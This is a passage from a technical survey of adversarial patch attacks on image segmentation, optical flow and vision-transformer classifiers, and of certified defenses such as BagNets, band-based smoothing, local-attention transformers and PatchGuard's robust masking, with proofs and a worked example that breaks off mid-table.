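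FCN's resistance to this attack doesn't prove that distant pixels couldn't affect its features. ResNet-50's receptive field extends more than 200 pixels from its center, so if the shared backbone was at least as deep as ResNet-50, a patch 150 pixels away could still affect FCN's features. That influence was apparently too weak for the attack to exploit.

The attacker could alter all static pixels beyond the given distance, but only by a limited amount, so these weren't patch attacks in the strict sense. A larger distance also left fewer pixels to alter, so the decline from left to right in the table reflects both distance and area. When Nakka and Salzmann limited the overall size of the change instead of the change to each pixel, success against PSPNet fell to 23% at 100 pixels and 0% at 150, while success against PSANet was still 66% and 44%.

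In another test, closer to an ordinary patch attack, Nakka and Salzmann learned one pattern from 100 images, again with a limit on each pixel's change, and placed it at the centre of 400 others. When the pattern covered 2.3% of the image, it changed the predicted labels of 4% of all pixels in FCN, 11% in PSPNet and 60% in PSANet. When it covered 9%, the shares rose to 18%, 83% and 90%.

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) extended the comparison to newer backbones in *Towards Robust Semantic Segmentation against Patch-based Attack via Attention Refinement*. They placed a 150-by-150-pixel patch in the lower right corner of images from ADE20K, a dataset of everyday scenes with 150 classes, and optimised it to make the network output a chosen set of wrong labels. One target replaced each class present in the image with an absent class, and the other was a pattern of stripes unrelated to the scene.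 The score is the mean intersection over union (mIoU) between the network's output and the attacker's target, so a high value means a successful attack.

They also mapped the effective receptive field of the central output, using gradients averaged over 1,000 images. They showed the maps as pictures but gave no number for the field's width.

| Backbone | Segmentation head | Effective receptive field | Replaced classes | Stripes |
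|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | UPerNet | small | 5.9% | 4.7% |
| Swin | SeMask | moderate | 29.3% | 26.1% |
| ViT | Segmenter | almost the whole image | 74.6% | 64.2% |

The attack succeeded more fully as the effective field widened. However, the rows also differed in the head, the part that turns the backbone's features into labels. Yuan and colleagues also report results with the UPerNet head on all three backbones, which allow a better comparison. The first target gave 5.9% for ConvNeXt, 20.8% for Swin and 79.2% for DeiT. The order was the same, and the gap between local and global attention was even larger. UPerNet itself pools features across the whole image, so a patch could influence distant parts of the image even in the ConvNeXt model, and the large difference is in how strong that influence was.

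Two other models help separate the effect of attention from that of the general transformer design. PoolFormer keeps the layout of a transformer but replaces attention with average pooling, and the attack scored only 9.6% on it. However, PoolFormer pools over small neighbourhoods, so it also removes mixing between distant parts of the image. The attack scored 40.4% on a ResNet-50 with a global attention module, compared with 7.0% on a ResNet-101 with the plain FCN head.

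An attack can destroy correct labels without achieving its target, so a low score doesn't mean that the network kept them. Yuan and colleagues also measured the share of pixels outside the patch that were still labelled correctly. Under the first target, that share fell from 80.2% to 9.1% in the ResNet-50 with global attention, and from 82.3% to 41.6% in Swin with UPerNet. It measures damage outside the patch more directly than the score does, but they don't report it for ConvNeXt.

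To test whether large attention weights carried the damage, Yuan and colleagues limited the weight on any single token to $T=0.3$. In SegFormer, another transformer for segmentation, the attack's score fell from 49.3% to 34.1%, while clean performance hardly changed. The reduction supports their explanation, but the cap doesn't limit the patch as a whole. If the patch fills $k$ of many tokens, their combined weight can still reach about

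$$\frac{kT}{kT+1-T}.$$

Ten tokens can receive at most 81% of the weight. On a grid of 16-pixel squares, a 150-pixel patch can fill 81 tokens and receive about 97%, which may explain why much of the attack's effect remained.

### Optical flow and the benefit of a wider field

Results from optical flow suggest that a wider receptive field does not always make a network more vulnerable. In *Attacking Optical Flow*, Ranjan, Janai and colleagues (2019) pasted the same patch at the same place in both frames of driving scenes. In one example with FlowNetC, a convolutional network, a patch covering 0.53% of the image disturbed the estimated motion over about half of the image.

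Error here is the average distance, in pixels, between the estimated and the true motion. A patch covering 2.1% of the image raised FlowNetC's error from 14.6 to 82.4 pixels. If the whole increase came from the area under the patch, the error there would have to average more than 3,000 pixels, over twice the width of the image, so most of the increase must have come from outside the patch. The error of SpyNet and PWC-Net, which estimate coarse motion first and then refine it, rose by only 5% and 7%.

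Ranjan and colleagues linked FlowNetC's vulnerability to adversarial patches to its encoder-decoder design, which shrinks the image to a coarse feature map and then enlarges it again. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Optical Flow Networks* (Schrodi, Saikia and Brox, 2021) identifies FlowNetS as a counterexample. It has the same general design, but an optimised patch raised its error only from 14.3 to 17.4 pixels even in the worst position, compared with 11.5 to 52.7 for FlowNetC.

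The important difference is FlowNetC's correlation layer, which uses dot products to compare features of the first frame with features of the second and find matching places. A repeating pattern, such as stripes, matches itself at many offsets, so the layer produces strong but ambiguous signals, which later layers spread into the surroundings. Schrodi and colleagues confirmed this by replacing parts of the attacked network's features with features from an image with a harmless noise patch. Replacing the correlation layer's output reduced the error from 26.0 to 12.7 pixels, while replacing the output of the layer that bypasses it did not reduce the error.

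They suggest that FlowNetC is vulnerable because its features have a small receptive field before the correlation layer. A 31-pixel-wide field can lie completely inside a 102-pixel patch, so the feature depends only on the attacker's pattern. A wider field also takes in clean surroundings, which can make the match unambiguous. To test this, they drew black and white stripes by hand, without optimisation, and placed them in the worst position for each network.

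| Network | Field before the first correlation | Error without patch | Error with stripes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNetC | 31 pixels | 11.5 | 46.1 |
| Robust FlowNetC | 103 pixels | 10.0 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 106 pixels | 5.9 | 8.7 |
| PWC-Net | 631 pixels | 12.6 | 16.9 |

Robust FlowNetC is their own redesign, with more layers before the correlation and a better training procedure, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the wider field. Still, the results are evidence against judging a network by field width alone. A wider field before a layer that matches features by content lets the patch affect more features, but it can also dilute the patch's influence with information from outside the patch.

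### Why studies disagree about transformers

By 2022, several studies had concluded that vision transformers resist adversarial attacks better than convolutional networks. Supporters of this view credited the transformers' ability to use features from the whole image, or their reliance on coarse structure rather than fine texture. Lovisotto and colleagues list these claims along with contrary ones.

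Part of the disagreement comes from mixing different threats. Much of the evidence concerns slight changes to every pixel, and Yuan and colleagues point out that the ranking of local and global attention can reverse between threats. Earlier work had found that Swin's local attention made classifiers less robust to whole-image changes than ViT's global attention did. In Yuan and colleagues' own patch attacks on segmentation, local attention was safer. They suggest that global attention helps a classifier find usable evidence elsewhere when noise covers the whole image, but spreads the damage when it starts in one place. Since the task changed along with the threat, the comparison doesn't show which change caused the reversal.

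Weak attacks are another part of the explanation, because they can change which model looks safer. With the patch at the centre of the image and plain gradient steps, Lovisotto and colleagues measured 44.2% accuracy for DeiT-B and 41.5% for ResNet-50. Adding momentum, an ordinary improvement to the optimiser, reversed the order, with accuracy falling to 20.9% for DeiT-B and 31.1% for ResNet-50. The attention term reduced DeiT-B further to 11.7%. Momentum also reversed the order when a corner patch had to produce one particular wrong label. Plain gradient steps succeeded on 14.1% of images for DeiT-B and 30.7% for ResNet-50, but with momentum the success rates were 75.2% and 38.9%.

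Attacks designed for transformers can also be weak. In *Patch-Fool*, Fu and colleagues rewarded high attention weights after softmax, where gradients can become very small. When Lovisotto and colleagues tested this loss in their own setup, DeiT-B kept 52.9% accuracy, far more than under the ordinary loss with momentum. They had removed *Patch-Fool*'s method for choosing the patch position and changed its optimiser, so they tested only the loss, not the full attack. In segmentation, the two attention losses performed about equally well, and the ranking of global and local attention didn't depend on the choice of attack. Yuan and colleagues used ten attacks, and the least successful against DeiT still scored 44%, compared with 34% for the most successful against Swin.

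Moving the patch from the corner to the centre reduced ResNet-50's accuracy under the strongest attack from 49.0% to 31.1%, but DeiT-B's only from 13.1% to 11.7%, so the gap between them shrank from 36 points to 19. A corner test alone therefore exaggerates the convolutional network's advantage against an attacker who can choose the position. Joshi, Jagatap and Hegde's *Adversarial Token Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2021) chooses patch positions by how much each token matters to the prediction, which could lower the transformers' figures as well.

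Training also affects accuracy under attack. ViT-B and DeiT-B have the same design, but under the same momentum attack with the patch in the corner, ViT-B kept 3.1% accuracy and DeiT-B kept 16.8%. The timm models were also trained differently from ResNet-50, so attention may not explain the whole gap between them. Gu and colleagues removed much of this uncertainty by training DeiT and ResNet models with the same settings, and they also found the transformers easier to fool with a small optimised patch.

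That result doesn't extend to every transformer. At an input size of 384 by 384, the lowest accuracy Lovisotto and colleagues found for DeiT-B with a central patch was 42.3%, higher than ResNet-50's 31.1% at 224 by 224. But the patch was still 16 by 16 pixels, so it covered 0.17% of the larger image, a third of the share it covered for ResNet-50. A fair comparison at 384 by 384 would need a ResNet-50 tested at that size with the same patch.

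## Building a network whose features each see a small part of the image

When Saha and colleagues penalised their detector for relying on distant pixels, the patch's effect at a distance shrank but didn't disappear. If all of a network's local features have small receptive fields, a patch can't affect the features far from it. Researchers have kept receptive fields small by using smaller filters in a convolutional network, by running a classifier on separate pieces of the image, and by limiting a transformer's attention to small groups of tokens.

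### BagNets

BagNets revive the idea of a bag-of-features classifier, which predates deep learning. Such a classifier has a vocabulary of "visual words", each a cluster of similar small image features. It counts how often each word occurs in an image and predicts the label from the counts, ignoring where the words occur. According to Brendel and Bethge, earlier bag-of-features classifiers ranked the correct class among their top five for up to 75% of ImageNet images (top-5 accuracy).

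A BagNet computes a 2,048-number vector for every window of $q$ by $q$ pixels, without assigning the window to a visual word. A linear classifier turns each vector into class scores, and the network averages the scores over all windows. *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues, 2025) describes the layers of BagNet-33. The network begins with a 1 by 1 and a 3 by 3 convolution instead of ResNet-50's 7 by 7 filters and max pooling. In each of the four stages, only the first block keeps its 3 by 3 filter. These five 3 by 3 layers produce the 33-pixel field. Replacing the last stage's 3 by 3 filter with a 1 by 1 filter would reduce the field to 17 pixels, the size used in one of the two smaller BagNets. Doing the same in the last two stages would reduce it to 9 pixels, the size used in the other.

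Because both the classifier and the averaging are linear, changes to separate parts of the image have separate effects. Let $\delta_1,\dots,\delta_m$ be changes to parts of the image $x$ that lie more than $q$ pixels apart. The class scores $z$ of a BagNet then satisfy

$$z(x)-z\Big(x+\sum_i\delta_i\Big)=\sum_i\big(z(x)-z(x+\delta_i)\big).$$

No window overlaps two of the changed parts, so each local score responds to at most one change, and the average adds up the responses. When BagNet-33 classifies an image with a patch on it, the damage therefore depends only on the patch and the part of the image within 32 pixels of it. The attacker can add evidence for a wrong class in that area and erase the evidence that was there, but can't weaken the evidence from the rest of the image. In a transformer with global attention, a patch can also weaken the evidence from the rest of the image.

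With 17-pixel windows, top-5 accuracy was 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet's in 2012. With 33-pixel windows, it was 87.6%. Brendel and Bethge also tested BagNet-33 after replacing each local score with 1 if it exceeded a threshold and 0 otherwise. For some thresholds, top-5 accuracy stayed within 3 to 4 percentage points of the original. The network's accuracy on clean images therefore hardly depends on very large local scores, which helps a defense that limits them.

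BagNets are slower than ResNet-50, the network they come from. Brendel and Bethge measured about 155 images a second for BagNets at all three window sizes, compared with 570 for ResNet-50. BagNets shrink the image less as it passes through the layers, so BagNet-33 computes 576 final features instead of 49. Xiang and colleagues' *PATCHCURE* (2023) reports 16.4 billion operations per image for BagNet-33 and 4.1 billion for ResNet-50, which is close to the ratio between Brendel and Bethge's speeds. Xiang and colleagues measured a smaller gap in speed, 192 images a second against 296 for ResNet-50, but they used different hardware and smaller batches and included image-loading time.

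### What BagNets revealed about ordinary networks

Brendel and Bethge built BagNets to make a network's decisions easier to explain, and researchers working on adversarial patches adopted them a year later. For each class, the local scores form a map of exactly how much each window contributed to the result. These maps showed that BagNets often identified the tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera.

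The good accuracy raised the question of whether ordinary networks also rely mainly on local evidence, although their receptive fields cover most or all of the image. Brendel and Bethge tested this in several ways:

- They scrambled photographs with a texture-synthesis algorithm that roughly preserves local features but destroys the overall shape. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, while people found many of the scrambled images hard to recognise. The algorithm doesn't work for ResNets and DenseNets, so this test covers only VGG.
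- They replaced squares covering about a quarter of the image with their average colour, first one at a time and then all together. In a BagNet, the separate effects add up to the joint effect. In VGG-16 they nearly did so for squares more than about 30 pixels apart, but deeper and more accurate networks deviated more.
- They used BagNet-17's maps to choose the 100 most important squares of 8 by 8 pixels, or 13% of the image, and masked them. This reduced the average probability of the leading class to 0.15 in VGG-16 and 0.26 in ResNet-50. DeepLIFT, the best of four standard methods for finding important pixels, reduced it to 0.16 and 0.38, although it had access to the tested network's weights and the BagNet didn't.

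These results come from convolutional networks of the 2010s and agree with the finding that effective receptive fields are much smaller than the full ones. They don't establish a limit on what a patch can do, because blanking a square is a much milder change than filling it with optimised content.

A BagNet's success shows that local evidence is enough for a task, but another network may solve the same task differently. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020), in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, trained networks to decide whether an image contained a closed outline among distracting line segments. The task seems to require following the whole line, yet BagNet-33 reached almost 90% accuracy, compared with 99.95% for ResNet-50. BagNet-33's maps pointed to a local clue, which was that only an open outline had loose ends on short line segments. When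 the researchers added short segments to the distractors, BagNet-33 failed but ResNet-50 still performed well without retraining, so ResNet-50 didn't depend heavily on that clue.

### Classifying crops and bands separately

A designer can also leave the network unchanged and restrict its input. In *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, Levine and Feizi (2020) classify an image many times, each time keeping one small region and blanking the rest. The region is either a square block or a band (a full-height column or full-width row), and one that crosses the image's edge continues on the opposite side. One network, trained on images blanked in the same way, classifies every region. Extra colour channels mark the blank pixels so the network can distinguish them from black ones. The final prediction combines the results from all positions.

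The method grew out of randomized smoothing, in which a classifier predicts from many randomly altered copies of an image. An earlier version, for attacks on scattered pixels, kept only a random selection of pixels in each copy. On MNIST, a dataset of small images of handwritten digits, it kept 45 of 784 pixels. There are about $4\times10^{73}$ ways to choose them, so it had to estimate the result from samples. An image has far fewer blocks or bands, so the newer method can classify all of them, which removes the randomness and the sampling error.

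Contiguous regions also avoid a patch more often than scattered pixels do. In Levine and Feizi's illustration, the image is 8 by 8 pixels, the patch is 3 by 3, and the classifier keeps four pixels. Four pixels chosen at random have a 46% chance of including at least one patch pixel. A 2 by 2 block overlaps the patch at only 16 of its 64 possible positions, or 25%.

There is one region per pixel position, so the earlier formula for corrupted features applies with a stride of 1. A patch of $m$ by $m$ pixels touches $(m+s-1)^2$ blocks or $m+s-1$ columns of width $s$.

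In a comparison on MNIST, Levine and Feizi found that a classifier was substantially more accurate on bands than on blocks, even though the bands had slightly fewer pixels. One possible reason is that a band crosses the object from one side to the other, while a block may lie entirely inside or outside it. A patch touches a similar share of bands and blocks when they are about the same size. On a 32 by 32 CIFAR-10 image, a column 4 pixels wide contains 128 pixels, and a 5 by 5 patch touches 25% of such columns. An 11 by 11 block contains 121 pixels, and the patch touches 22% of such blocks.

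The bound holds for any classifier, because pixels outside the region are blanked before the classifier runs. The classifier can therefore include components such as squeeze-and-excitation blocks, which would make a BagNet's features depend on the whole image. The only requirement is that no step before the blanking, such as normalising by the image's own mean, carries information from one region to another.

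This flexibility requires a lot of computation. A convolutional network does as much work on a mostly blank image as on a full one, and it repeats that work for every position. A 224-by-224-pixel image has 224 columns and 50,176 blocks. Xiang and colleagues count 921 billion operations per image for the column version with ResNet-50, about 224 times as many as one ordinary pass. In their tests, it processed 1.5 images a second. A BagNet also gives a separate answer for each window, but it needs only one pass because neighbouring windows share most of the computation.

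Transformers reduce the computation because they can skip the blank tokens outside a band. Smoothed ViT, ECViT and ViP, three defenses from 2022, apply the band method to transformers. The fastest version of Smoothed ViT needs 63 billion operations, compared with 17.6 billion for one pass of ViT-B. It handles about 20 images a second, roughly a ninth of ViT-B's speed, and the most robust version handles fewer than one.

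### Transformers with local attention

ViT-SRF (short for "small receptive field"), the transformer that Xiang and colleagues designed for *PATCHCURE*, produces all its local features in one pass. It keeps the twelve layers and 14 by 14 token grid of ViT-B, but divides the tokens into fixed groups, and each token attends only to tokens in its own group. The groups are squares of 2 by 2 tokens or strips of 14 by 1 or 14 by 2.

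The groups stay the same in every layer, so information never crosses between them and each token's receptive field is a single group at any depth. Swin shifts its windows between layers, so changes spread from one window to others.

The class token needs special treatment. If all groups shared one class token, as in an ordinary ViT, it would gather information from every group, including the patch's, in the first layer. In the second layer, every group's tokens would attend to it, so the patch could affect all 196 image tokens. Stopping the image tokens from attending to the class token would protect them, but the class token would still attend to them and be corrupted.

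A safe alternative is to give each group its own class token and never merge these tokens between layers. Xiang and colleagues mention that local attention requires adding and removing class tokens, and their operation counts are consistent with this arrangement. Using 2 by 2 groups would give 49 groups of five tokens, or 245 tokens, 24% more than ViT-B's 197. Xiang and colleagues count 21.1 billion operations for this version, 20% more than they count for ViT-B. At the end, ViT-SRF averages its local features and applies a linear classifier, so each position has its own class scores, as in a BagNet.

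A patch corrupts every token in each group it touches, so it does the most damage where it straddles as many group borders as possible. For a 32 by 32 patch, the counts are as follows.

| Attention group | Pixels per group | Groups touched | Tokens corrupted | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 32 × 32 | 4 of 49 | 16 of 196 | 8% |
| 14 × 1 | 224 × 16 | 3 of 14 | 42 of 196 | 21% |
| 14 × 2 | 224 × 32 | 2 of 7 | 56 of 196 | 29% |
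| Global attention | 224 × 224 | 1 of 1 | 196 of 196 | 100% |

The patch's position matters more here than in a BagNet. If the patch lines up with a 2 by 2 group, it corrupts only four tokens, or 2%, but moving it one pixel both horizontally and vertically raises the number to 16. In BagNet-33, the patch corrupts the same number of features at every position away from the border. With either network, a defender has to assume the worst position.

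Long strips have an advantage over more compact groups of the same size. A 14 by 1 strip and a 7 by 2 group both contain 14 tokens, but the full-height strip has neighbours only to its left and right. A patch can straddle the borders of 7 by 2 groups in both directions and touch four of them, which corrupts 56 tokens instead of the 42 it would corrupt with strips.

Local attention hardly changes the speed. With 2 by 2 groups, the number of token pairs that attend to each other falls from 19,110 to 294, excluding class tokens, but most of a ViT-B's computation at this image size processes each token separately. The three versions processed between 167 and 195 images a second, compared with 192 for ViT-B. The 2 by 2 version was the slowest because it has the most groups, and each group adds some overhead.

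### The accuracy cost of small windows

Xiang and colleagues measured the accuracy of these networks on ImageNet before adding any rule to protect the prediction. The figures are top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the correct class has the highest score. The corrupted shares are for a 32 by 32 patch in its worst position.

| Network | Receptive field in pixels | Corruptible share | Top-1 accuracy |
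|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-17 | 17 × 17 | 5% | 67.3% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 × 33 | 11% | 73.0% |
| ViT-SRF, 2 × 2 | 32 × 32 | 8% | 72.7% |
| ViT-SRF, 14 × 1 | 224 × 16 | 21% | 77.4% |
| ViT-SRF, 14 × 2 | 224 × 32 | 29% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-50 | whole image | 100% | 80.1% |
| ViT-B | whole image | 100% | 83.7% |

Accuracy rises with window size, and so does the share of features that the patch can corrupt. BagNet-33 and the 2 by 2 version of ViT-SRF have nearly the same window size and accuracy, although one uses convolution and the other attention. This suggests that window size matters more than the operation inside the window. The 14 by 2 version comes within a percentage point of ResNet-50's accuracy, and the patch still cannot affect 71% of its tokens.

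Comparing ViT-B with ViT-SRF isolates the effect of small windows on accuracy better than comparing ResNet-50 with the BagNets. A 1 by 1 filter has a ninth of the weights of a 3 by 3 filter, so a BagNet loses capacity along with its wide field, whereas restricting attention removes no weights. ViT-B's accuracy fell by 4.3 points with strips of 14 by 2 tokens, 6.3 points with strips of 14 by 1, and 11.0 points with squares of 2 by 2. However, all the ViTs started from the masked autoencoder's pretrained weights, which were learned with global attention. Pretraining with local attention might change these drops.

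The training recipe also affects accuracy. Xiang and colleagues trained BagNet-33 from scratch with a newer recipe and reached 73.0% top-1 accuracy, compared with about 67% for the originally released weights. Older BagNet results therefore understate how much a network can recognise from small windows.

Much of the loss probably comes from evidence that no single window contains. BagNets recognise flamingos by their beaks, so they easily confuse flamingos with storks and other birds. A larger window could include more of the body as well as the beak. A BagNet also can't check whether the parts fit together, because it adds up evidence from separate windows. Brendel and Bethge give the example of an image of five unconnected wheels, which would provide more evidence for "bike" than a normal photograph of a bicycle.

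A window can also be ambiguous without the rest of the image. BagNet-33 labelled a picture of a cleaver "Granny Smith" because the edges of some green cucumber pieces looked like an apple. VGG-16 misclassified the same photograph, so a wide receptive field doesn't guarantee that a network uses the context. Many windows show only plain background, and their scores dilute the useful ones in the average.

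Another problem with ViT-SRF is that a border between groups can cut through an animal's eye, so that no group contains the whole eye. BagNet's windows overlap, so at least one usually contains all of it. Strips that run from top to bottom partly avoid this problem because they have no horizontal borders.

### Bounded fields in 2025 and 2026

Few recent patch defenses introduce a new classifier with a bounded receptive field. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), a defense for images with several labels, divides certified defenses into those with small receptive fields and those that mask parts of the input. It describes PatchCleanser, a masking defense that works with ordinary networks, as the state of the art. Lyu and colleagues (2025) and *MRCert* (2026) also use masking. PATCHCURE's local-attention transformers therefore remain a reasonable reference point for ImageNet classifiers with a bounded receptive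 field.

Researchers still use BagNets to explain decisions, often as part of a larger system. Abbaspour Onari and colleagues combined BagNet-33 with ResNet-50 to diagnose a muscle disease from MRI scans. An attention module merges BagNet-33's local features with ResNet-50's global features, and the merged network classified better than either network alone. It has no useful bound on a patch's reach, since a patch anywhere can change the result through the ResNet-50 branch.

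*Beyond receptive fields* (2026) adds evidence that global normalisation can undo a limit on how much of the input each feature sees. In networks that label each element of a sequence, normalisation over the whole sequence can supply most of the context. The experiments didn't involve images.

The most direct successor to BagNets is a network for face verification, the task of deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Ozturk, Bhatta and colleagues (2025), in *Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification*, cut face images of 112 by 112 pixels into overlapping windows and pass each through the same ResNet. One version uses 33 windows of 28 by 28 pixels, and another uses five windows of 56 by 56. The network averages the windows' feature vectors and compares the averages of the two photographs. With $f_i^A$ and $f_j^B$ for the vectors of photographs $A$ and $B$, the similarity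 is

$$\mathrm{sim}(A,B)=\frac{\sum_i\sum_j f_i^A\cdot f_j^B}{\big\lVert\sum_i f_i^A\big\rVert\,\big\lVert\sum_j f_j^B\big\rVert}.$$

The small windows gave competitive results, and the larger ones outperformed the best existing methods. In a separate experiment, a single 56-pixel window from the centre of the face was about as accurate as the full image. Small windows therefore reduced accuracy much less in this task than on ImageNet, perhaps because a face fills the image and each window shows roughly the same part of the face in every image.

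Ozturk and colleagues designed the network to make its decisions explainable, and its limit on how much of the image each feature sees offers little protection against patches. The larger windows overlap in the middle of the face, where a 2 by 2 pixel patch can touch all five. A 16 by 16 patch, which covers 2% of the image, can touch nearly half of the 28-pixel windows. A corrupted window also changes the length in the denominator of the similarity formula, which rescales the contribution of every clean window.

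## Combining local evidence so that a few corrupted features cannot decide

Small receptive fields limit how many local features a patch can corrupt, but not how large the scores at those positions can be. A BagNet averages its local scores just as ResNet-50 does, so a few extreme scores can outweigh all the others. In BagNet-17, a 32 by 32 patch can corrupt 36 of the 676 features. An attacker can then overturn a class's 2-point lead in the average score by shifting the difference between that class and a rival by 38 points at each corrupted position.

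Shifts of tens of points are realistic. The extreme scores that Xiang and colleagues reported in *PatchGuard* came from an attacked ResNet-50, but BagNets produce large scores even without an attack. In the same paper, capping BagNet-17's scores at 50 on ImageNette lowered clean accuracy from 95.5% to 94.7%, so some clean scores must exceed 50.

Write $u_{i,c}$ for the local score of class $c$ at position $i$, $y$ for the correct class, and $K$ for the set of positions that a patch in a given place can corrupt. If $u'$ are the scores under attack, the lead of the correct class over a rival $c$ is

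$$\sum_{i\notin K}(u_{i,y}-u_{i,c})+\sum_{i\in K}(u'_{i,y}-u'_{i,c}).$$

The patch can't change the first sum. If no term of the second sum can fall below $-B$, the lead stays positive whenever

$$\sum_{i\notin K}(u_{i,y}-u_{i,c})>B\,|K| .$$

A certificate requires this inequality to hold for every rival class and every patch position. Plain averaging gives no useful value of $B$. A secure aggregation rule either gives one or removes the corrupted terms. Checking the inequality requires the correct label, so researchers certify labelled test images, while a deployed classifier only runs the aggregation rule.

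### Clipping the local scores

Clipped BagNet, which Zhang, Yuan and colleagues proposed in 2020, passes each local score through a function with a limited range. As Xiang and colleagues describe it, the function is

$$\mathrm{clip}(u)=\tanh(0.05\,u-1),$$

and its values lie between −1 and 1. Scores of 0, 20, 40 and 100 become −0.76, 0, 0.76 and 0.999. Raising a score from 100 to 1,000 therefore gains the attacker less than 0.001.

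At a corrupted position, the worst case is a clipped score of −1 for the correct class and 1 for a rival. The difference is −2, so $B=2$, and $k$ corrupted positions can contribute at most $2k$ against the correct class. The image is certified if the correct class's total lead at the unaffected positions exceeds $2k$. For BagNet-17 and a 32-pixel patch, $k$ is 36, so the lead must exceed 72. A position where the correct class scores 40 and the rival 0 before clipping adds 1.52 to the lead, so 48 such positions among the 640 unaffected ones are enough if the differences at the others sum to zero.

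The proof depends on $k$. If the patch is 33 pixels wide instead of 32, it can corrupt 7 by 7 features instead of 6 by 6, and the required lead rises from 72 to 98. Two separate 32-pixel patches can corrupt 72 features and require a lead of 144. A designer who mistakenly uses a stride of 16 instead of 8 would calculate 9 corrupted features and a required lead of 18, and would certify images whose predicted class a patch may be able to change. With the correct $k$, the rule works for any number of patches because the bound doesn't depend on where the corrupted features lie.

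However, the attacker's scores stay in the sum, and every corrupted position can count fully against the correct class. On CIFAR-10, Xiang and colleagues measured 84.2% clean accuracy for Clipped BagNet but only 9.3% certified accuracy against a patch covering 2.4% of the image.

### One vote per band

Levine and Feizi classify separate bands of the image and combine the results by voting. A band votes for every class whose score from the network exceeds a threshold, so it can vote for several classes or for none, for instance when it shows only plain background. The class with the most votes wins, and ties go to the class with the lower index.

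A corrupted band can withdraw its vote from the correct class and give it to a rival, which reduces the lead by 2. A patch $m$ pixels wide touches $m+s-1$ bands of width $s$, so the prediction is certain to survive if

$$n_y\;\ge\;n_c+2(m+s-1)\quad\text{for every rival } c,$$

where $n_y$ and $n_c$ are the vote counts in the clean image. The lead must be larger by one vote if the rival would win a tie.

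The best-known setting on CIFAR-10 uses columns 4 pixels wide against a 5 by 5 patch. The patch touches $5+4-1=8$ of the 32 columns, and the required lead is 16 votes. If 22 columns vote for "cat" and 5 for "dog", the lead is 17, and "cat" still wins 14 to 13 under the worst possible attack. If the count is 20 to 6, the lead is 14, and an attacker who controls eight "cat" columns could make "dog" win 14 to 12.

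Levine and Feizi's method reached 57.6% certified accuracy and 83.8% clean accuracy in this setting. An earlier method by Chiang and colleagues, which bounds every intermediate value in the network, reached 30.3% and 47.8%, respectively. On MNIST, the earlier method certified more images, 60.4% against 52.4%. Letting bands abstain substantially increased the number of certified images on MNIST but made little difference on CIFAR-10.

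A 6-pixel patch touches nine columns and raises the required lead to 18. Two 5-pixel patches can touch 16 columns, which raises it to 32, and a class can reach that lead only if every column votes for it and none votes for a rival. The required lead also depends on the spacing between columns. If only every fourth column is classified, there are eight columns, and one 5-pixel patch touches two of them. The required lead is then 4 out of 8 votes, but using a lead of 4 with all 32 columns would make the certificate invalid.

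### Robust masking

Robust masking, the aggregation rule in *PatchGuard*, removes the most suspicious part of the evidence for each class. It uses a window of $w$ by $w$ features, where $w$ is the largest number of features that the patch can corrupt along one side. For every class separately, Xiang and colleagues carry out four steps:

1. Set all negative local scores for the class to zero.
2. Add up the scores inside the window at every possible position on the feature map.
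3. Remove the scores in the window with the highest sum.
4. Add up the scores that remain.

The class with the highest remaining sum becomes the label. Setting negative scores to zero stops the attacker from using a large negative score to cancel clean evidence for the correct class. It reduces accuracy on clean images only slightly, from 95.9% to 95.5% for BagNet-17 on ImageNette.

If the patch produces high scores for a wrong class, its window has the highest sum and the defense removes it. The attacker can avoid this only by keeping the patch's scores low, and scores that low add too little to change the result.

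The algorithm also has an optional threshold $T$ between 0 and 1. It removes the window with the most evidence for a class only if that window holds more than a fraction $T$ of the class's total evidence. The default is $T=0$, so it always removes a window, even from clean images.

### The proof in four cases

Lemma 1 in *PatchGuard* limits how much evidence any class can have after the attack. Let $t$ be the evidence for the class outside the corrupted window, which the attacker can't change. Let $e$ be the evidence inside the corrupted window, which the attacker chooses, and $e'$ the evidence that the defense removes. What remains is

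$$S=t+e-e'.$$

- **The defense removes exactly the corrupted window.** Then $e'=e$ and $S=t$.
- **It removes a window that doesn't overlap the corrupted one.** It chose that window because no other had a higher sum, so $e\le e'$ and $S\le t$.
- **It removes a window that partly overlaps the corrupted one.** Let $q_1$ be the clean evidence it removes, $q_2$ the corrupted evidence it removes and $q_3$ the corrupted evidence it leaves. Then $e=q_2+q_3$ and $e'=q_1+q_2$. The removed window again has the highest sum, so $q_3\le q_1$. The defense therefore removes at least as much clean evidence as it leaves corrupted evidence, and $S=t+q_3-q_1\le t$.
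- **It removes nothing.** This requires that no window exceeds the threshold, so $e/(e+t)\le T$. Rearranging gives $e\le tT/(1-T)$ and therefore $S\le t/(1-T)$.

The bound $t/(1-T)$ covers all four cases. With $T=0$ it equals $t$, so the attacker can't raise a wrong class's evidence above what it already had outside the patch's window. With $T=0.5$ the attacker can double that evidence. In tests on ImageNette with a patch covering 2% of the pixels, certified accuracy fell from 86.7% at $T=0$ to 38.7% at $T=0.6$ and zero at $T=1$, where the defense never removes anything. Clean accuracy rose only from 95.0% to 95.5%.

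The certificate needs a lower bound on the evidence left for the correct class. The attacker minimizes this evidence by setting all of that class's scores inside the corrupted window to zero. Zero is optimal because the defense removes the highest-scoring window, which leaves the smallest sum that removing any one window could leave, and raising a score can't make that sum smaller. The defense then removes a second window from the correct class, which is full of clean evidence.

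The certification check goes through every possible corrupted window. For each incorrect class, it adds up the clean evidence outside that window. For the correct class, it adds up the evidence that remains after excluding both that window and the strongest remaining window. If any incorrect class has a higher sum for any window, the image isn't certified.

### A numerical example

Suppose a feature map has eight positions in a row and the patch can corrupt any two adjacent positions. The correct label is "cat" and the only other label is "dog". Two images have the following local scores.

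| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A, cat | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 32 |
| Image B, cat | 1 | 2 | 8 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 32 |
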